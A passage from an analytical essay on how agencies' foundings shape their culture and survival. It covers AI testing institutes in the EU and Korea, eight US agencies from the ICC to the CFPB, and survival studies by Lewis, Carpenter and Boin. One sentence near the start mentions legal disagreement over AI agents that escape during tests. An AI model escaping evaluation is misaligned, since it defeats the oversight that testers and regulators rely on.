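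None of the three bodies has gained much independence. The AI Office is part of a department that also promotes AI, and the Korean institute depends on a ministry that is spending over 200 times as much on AI performance and infrastructure as on safety. Neither law insulates the testers the way Congress tried to insulate the CFPB.

The laws have probably slowed recruitment only slightly so far, because the host bodies' rules matter more. The Korean institute was borrowing staff from ETRI before the act existed, and Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* still directs applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. The Commission's personnel rules are much older than the AI Act. AISI hired faster because it had exceptions from civil service rules, and a statute could make those exceptions permanent.

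The loss of flexibility from writing rules into law is easier to see. The AI Act fixed the start of enforcement at two years after the law took effect, and lawyers still disagree about how its wording applies to AI agents that escape during tests. Japan, by contrast, could change its institute's priorities at a cabinet meeting. But some laws are easier to change than others, and South Korea amended its AI act twice within a year of enacting it.

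Mandates can also change without a new law. The international network of testing bodies began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members and the United States as chair. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own bodies, while South Korea and Japan kept it. The new name therefore reflects the politics of two influential members more than the work of the other members' staff.

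Two or three years are too few to judge whether any of these bodies has a lasting culture. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Kim was still running the Korean institute he had opened, and his term ends in November 2027. If the ministry then chooses someone from outside ETRI with different priorities, it will be easier to tell which of the institute's practices depended on him.

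## What the cases share, where they differ and what larger samples show

The AI bodies are too young to show whether the effects of a founding last. American agencies founded between 1887 and 2010 have a longer record, and most still keep something from their first years, usually a legal power, a procedure or a way of organizing staff. A first leader's idea of the agency's purpose has survived less often.

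### The eight cases side by side

The CPSC, OSHA and the CFPB count as one case because all three show how bargaining over a statute can constrain or shield an agency.

| Agency | Legal form of founding | First or refounding leader | Source of early staff | Defining early act | What lasted | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | Statute, 1887 | Thomas Cooley, 1887–91 | Mainly lawyers | Deciding complaints in published opinions | Trial-like hearings | Laws of 1906 and 1920; deregulation; abolition in 1995 |
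| Forest Service | Transfer by statute, 1905, with powers from 1897 | Gifford Pinchot, 1898–1910 | Trained foresters and local rangers | The "Use Book" and grazing fees | Career system; regional offices | Fires of 1910; environmental laws; court rulings |
| FDA | Statute, 1906, given to an existing bureau | Harvey Wiley, 1883–1912 | Agriculture Department chemists and new inspectors | "Poison Squad" experiments | An inspection staff | Laws of 1938, 1962 and 1992 |
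| FBI | Attorney general's order, 1908; refounded by order, 1924 | J. Edgar Hoover, 1924–72 | Detectives, later lawyers and accountants | Dismissals and new hiring rules, 1924 | Exemption from the competitive civil service; focus on cases | Guidelines of 1976; attacks of 2001 |
| TVA | Statute, 1933 | Arthur Morgan, 1933–38, with two other directors | Land-grant colleges; engineers and lawyers | Farm agreement with the colleges; public power contracts | Public ownership | Wartime demand for power; 1959 bond law; end of non-power funding |
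| NASA | Statute, 1958 | Keith Glennan, 1958–61; James Webb, 1961–68 | Aeronautics laboratories and the Army's missile agency | Giving most work to contractors | Confidence in its own engineering | Smaller budgets after Apollo; two shuttle accidents |
| EPA | Reorganization plan, 1970 | William Ruckelshaus, 1970–73 and 1983–85 | 15 programmes from five agencies | 180-day ultimatums to three cities | Offices divided by type of pollution | Deadlines set by Congress; cuts of 1981–83 and 2025–26 |
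| CPSC | Statute, 1972 | Richard Simpson, 1973–76 | Mainly the FDA's product safety staff | Letting a trade association draft its first standard | Reliance on voluntary standards | Amendments of 1981; dismissals of 2025 |
| OSHA | Statute, 1970 | George Guenther, 1971–73 | Labor Department safety staff | Adopting about 4,400 existing standards | Separate appeals and research bodies | Supreme Court ruling of 1980; economic reviews |
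| CFPB | Statute, 2010 | Elizabeth Warren, 2010–11 (set-up only) | Bank regulators and outside recruits | Complaint system and new mortgage forms | Funding through the Federal Reserve | Supreme Court ruling of 2020; new leadership in 2025 |

Most of these agencies began with people who had already done similar work elsewhere in government. Their first leaders could choose only some of the staff, which gave them less opportunity for the kind of influence Wilson expected founders to have. Hoover had the most freedom to choose staff, but he became director nearly sixteen years after the FBI opened.

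### Which traits pass the tests

Several traits were tested when an agency got a new head from outside who wanted something different. The EPA's commitment to enforcement survived, recovering soon after Anne Gorsuch left. The FBI's focus on criminal cases outlasted Robert Mueller's first attempts to change it, though that focus came only partly from Hoover. The Forest Service's career system was hardly tested in this way before 2025, because nearly all its chiefs had risen through the ranks. The result there is still unclear, since Tom Schultz resigned while the courts were considering his reorganization. The CFPB's early habits of inspection and enforcement did not last under Russell Vought, who largely stopped that work.

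Other traits survived changes in circumstances that should have ended them. The ICC kept its trial-like hearings through two new mandates, and NASA kept its confidence after losing much of the testing that had justified it. The Forest Service kept suppressing fires despite its own scientists' objections, but that policy owed more to the fires of 1910 than to Pinchot. By contrast, the TVA's alliance with the land-grant colleges faded along with the fertilizer programme, and in 1938 Congress replaced the FDA's original method of pursuing dangerous drugs only after they had gone on sale.

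The evidence is weakest when comparing agencies with similar tasks. The Forest Service and the National Park Service both fought fires for decades under different founding laws, which suggests that the task or the era explains much of the habit. The laws behind the FDA and the EPA's chemicals programme put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The contrast between the two supports the view that statutes shape agencies, but drugs and industrial chemicals are different enough to leave some doubt. None of the ten agencies clearly passes all three tests.

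### Tenure, professions and mandates

How long a leader's decision lasts seems to depend more on how many other people come to rely on it than on how long the leader stays. Hoover stayed long enough to recruit several generations of agents, yet his successor dropped the ban on female agents within weeks. Cooley served only about four years, but the ICC was still holding trial-like hearings half a century later. The railroads and the commission's staff had come to rely on those hearings, while the ban depended mainly on Hoover.

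Pinchot's foresters shared a profession, a school and a manual, so they could apply his ideas without him. The EPA merged specialists who had trained in different fields and worked under different laws, and they stayed divided by type of pollution. NASA was also formed by a merger, but engineers dominated most of its parts. They disagreed about methods but shared a respect for technical judgement, which made it easier for the agency to develop a common culture.

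The Forest Service's 1897 law had a broad clause, which Pinchot exploited, and a detailed one on timber sales, which foresters ignored until a court enforced it in 1975. Broad wording gives a first leader more influence, but it gives later leaders the same freedom. The FBI is the clearest example. It has no charter, and attorneys general have repeatedly rewritten the rules for its investigations.

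Refoundings had at least as much effect as foundings on several of these agencies. The FDA got its veto over new drugs 32 years after its first statute, and the ICC's turn towards the railroads followed its new mandate of 1920. But even Hoover did not start afresh, since he kept the FBI's old intelligence files.

### Similar foundings, different outcomes

Pinchot and Wiley are the most alike of the founders. Both were scientists who ran bureaus in the Department of Agriculture, campaigned with women's clubs and won national laws within about a year of each other. Both had left by 1912. Pinchot's doctrine guided foresters for decades, while Wiley lost his main fight over food preservatives. Strong personalities alone cannot explain this difference, because Pinchot controlled land and could make rules for it directly, whereas Wiley depended on prosecutors and on superiors who overruled him.

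The EPA and OSHA began almost as close together, both under President Richard Nixon. The EPA opened in December 1970, the same month that Congress passed OSHA's law. Ruckelshaus's early cases gave the EPA credibility, while Guenther's hasty adoption of old standards brought OSHA ridicule. Their choices explain less of what came later, because Congress soon gave the EPA stronger laws but had divided OSHA's authority from the start.

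These agencies also share features that neither leader chose. The laws of the early 1970s gave outsiders unusual power to make regulators act, through petitions to the CPSC, workers' requests for OSHA inspections and lawsuits to enforce the EPA's deadlines. Stinchcombe's theory of eras predicts this kind of resemblance.

### How many agencies survive

Kaufman found that 27 of the federal units he counted in 1923, about 15 per cent, had disappeared by 1973, which implies a starting group of roughly 180. Most of the 421 units he examined did not yet exist in 1923, though some writers compare the 27 with all 421.

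Kaufman's method also favoured survivors, because he compared lists from 1923 and 1973 and so missed any unit that opened and closed between those years. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, such as independent commissions.

The political scientist David Lewis tried to avoid this bias by tracing every new agency listed in the government's official manual, whether or not it survived. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he counted 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gave the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent. He left out advisory commissions and research institutions, and did not count a change of name as an ending.

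Politics strongly affected which agencies ended. With other factors held constant, an agency's yearly risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled when one party had controlled both the White House and the House of Representatives when the agency was founded and the other party later controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

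Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, then examined five features that insulate an agency from a president's influence: creation by statute, exclusion from reorganization plans, exemption from normal White House budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and limits on how many of them could belong to one party. His slightly revised data covered 423 agencies, of which 250 had ended. Only 14 per cent of the agencies had leaders with fixed terms, and 5 per cent had party limits.

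Insulated agencies lasted significantly longer. Lewis argues that they stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them, but he assumed this closeness instead of measuring it. Powerful supporters may also help an agency both win a protective statute and survive, which would make the statute's effect look larger than it is. Lewis controlled for the agency's type of work and for political conditions at its creation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

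### How the risk changes with age

Many scholars once thought that a new agency was most likely to die right after its creation and grew safer each year as it gained allies. Theories of structural choice imply that an agency is safest at first, while its founding coalition protects it, and more at risk later, when that coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed a third pattern in *Political Learning from Rare Events*. In their model, politicians know little about a new agency and learn mainly from scandals and failures, which are rare. Closing an agency costs money and is hard to reverse, so politicians wait until the evidence against it is strong. The risk of closure is therefore close to zero at first, rises as bad agencies accumulate failures, and falls once most of them have closed. Older agencies are safer in this model even if no agency grows stronger with age.

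The authors tested the model on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, excluding those that Congress had meant to be temporary. Of these, 227 had ended. The risk of ending did rise and then fall. In their most flexible analysis, the odds of ending were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. They give the peak as five years in the abstract and twelve in the conclusion. Their statistical models put it anywhere between two and twelve years, so the rise and fall is more reliable than any exact date for the peak.

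Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the budget deficit was large, even though politicians often justify closing agencies as a way to save money. Closing one has immediate costs, such as severance pay and moving its work elsewhere, and a government short of money may prefer to postpone them.

### The New Deal agencies

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 federal bodies created between 1933 and 1936, during President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All were founded in nearly the same political conditions, under a Democratic president and Congress during an economic crisis. By 2007 only 16 still existed, including the TVA and the Social Security Administration. About 54 per cent had lasted no more than 12 years.

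Hostile successors closed few of the lost agencies. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83 per cent of them ended. Agencies often ended because their original task had shrunk. Those set up to relieve poverty, for instance, lasted about eight years on average.

Some features of an agency's original design had opposite effects at different ages. Having a board or commission increased an agency's risk of termination at first, then reduced it after about six and a half years. Independence from existing departments became an advantage after about five and a half years. Being close to the president helped young agencies but harmed older ones. A clause setting an end date made no significant difference, and some agencies continued past that date.

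Boin and colleagues conclude that designers should leave an agency room to adapt because no design can guarantee its survival. This advice goes beyond their evidence, because they did not measure how well agencies adapted. Their results do show that a protective feature may take years to become useful, but with only 47 closures the exact turning points are uncertain. The effect of distance from the president also changed when they added other factors to the analysis.

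### Why survival is not the same as culture

An agency's staff can keep working for the government after the agency is legally abolished. In *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (2020), the political scientist Brian Libgober used 200 million federal personnel records from 1974 to 2016 to follow the employees of agencies that Congress had abolished for poor performance. He compared them with similar employees elsewhere in government and found that abolition usually had no detectable effect on their pay or on whether they kept a federal job.

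Grain regulation shows how hard it is to say when an agency has ended. In 1922, Congress set up an office in the Department of Agriculture to regulate trading in grain futures, which are contracts to buy or sell grain at a later date. Lewis lists this office, the Grain Futures Administration, among the forgotten agencies that ended, while Libgober treats it under its later name, the Commodity Exchange Authority, as one body that lasted until 1974. Congress then replaced it with a new commission and moved its employees there. The employees may well have taken their old habits with them, but personnel records cannot show this.

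Conversely, an agency can continue to exist in law after it stops doing most of its work. In 2025 officials from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency put almost all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, on leave and ordered an end to nearly half of its grants, according to Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure*. A count of legal closures would not have included AmeriCorps. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge this problem but think such cases are rare. They mention the ICC, which budget cuts had arguably made ineffective before Congress abolished it.

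### Evidence from outside the United States

In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin McDonnell studies small groups of officials who work unusually well inside weak states. She concentrates on Ghana and adds cases from Nigeria, Kenya, Brazil and early twentieth-century China. She argues that skilled, public-spirited officials achieve little when a government scatters them across many offices, because the people around them work differently. When enough of them work together in one small unit, they can set its standards and teach them to newcomers. The unit also needs some control over its hiring, or outsiders can fill it with political appointees.

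McDonnell credits the first group of staff more than a heroic first leader. Her argument fits the Forest Service, where Pinchot's recruits kept his methods going without him. She also compared effective units with poorly performing ones in the same government, which makes her evidence stronger than a collection of success stories. But she began by looking for successes, and members of an admired group may exaggerate in interviews how different they are from everyone else.

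Research on Brazil deals with this problem by including agencies of all kinds. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from Stanford University's research centre CDDRL, describes a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 federal officials by Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama. Officials who thought their agency was more independent of politicians also rated its work more highly. Freedom from detailed rules helped only up to a point, and both effects depended on the agency's resources and the skills of its staff. The study does not examine foundings, and because the same officials rated both independence and performance, those who liked their agency may have rated it highly on both. Still, it suggests that the same freedom could have very different results in a weak agency and a strong one.

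### Why famous agencies flatter their founders

Nine of the ten agencies in the American comparison still exist, but more than half of those in Lewis's count had ended. Scholars usually choose an agency because it became important, then look for the reason in its early years. Lewis similarly observes that people tend to remember the old agencies that survived.

Studying only the agencies that survived can mislead. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies and gives half of them forceful first leaders, and 40 per cent of each half survive. Twenty agencies with forceful founders will survive and 30 will close. A historian who writes only about those 20 will conclude that strong founders build lasting institutions, although the founders had no effect on survival.

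The Renegotiation Board is a real example of an agency that such a historian would miss. Its job was to recover excess profits from defence contractors, and by the 1970s it was doing that job badly. Goodwin Chase, a combative banker on the board, exposed its failings in his dissents and became chairman under President Jimmy Carter. Recoveries rose in 1977 and 1978. Libgober suggests that contractors had fought to end the board because it was showing signs of becoming effective, while its opponents in Congress argued that it was obsolete. Its legal authority had already lapsed in 1976, and its funding ended in March 1979. If the board had survived, Chase might now be known as its second founder.

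Founders also supply much of the evidence about themselves. Hoover wrote the foreword to the authorized history of the FBI, and much of what is known about the EPA's first months comes from Ruckelshaus's interviews. Written laws are less open to this bias, because anyone can check whether an old clause still binds an agency. This may be one reason the evidence for lasting statutes looks stronger than that for lasting cultures.

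None of the large American studies measures a founder's influence directly. Lewis recorded features such as boards and fixed terms, as did Boin and colleagues, but not what first leaders did or what staff believed. NASA's 2004 culture survey came closer by comparing employees who had joined in different decades, but it began 46 years after the agency opened and included only those who had stayed. Because personnel records track individual employees over time, a researcher could use them to identify an agency's first recruits and check whether its decisions changed as they left. Comparing offices that lost their first recruits early with offices that kept them would also help separate the recruits' influence from that of the agency's law, since both groups of offices would be under the same law.
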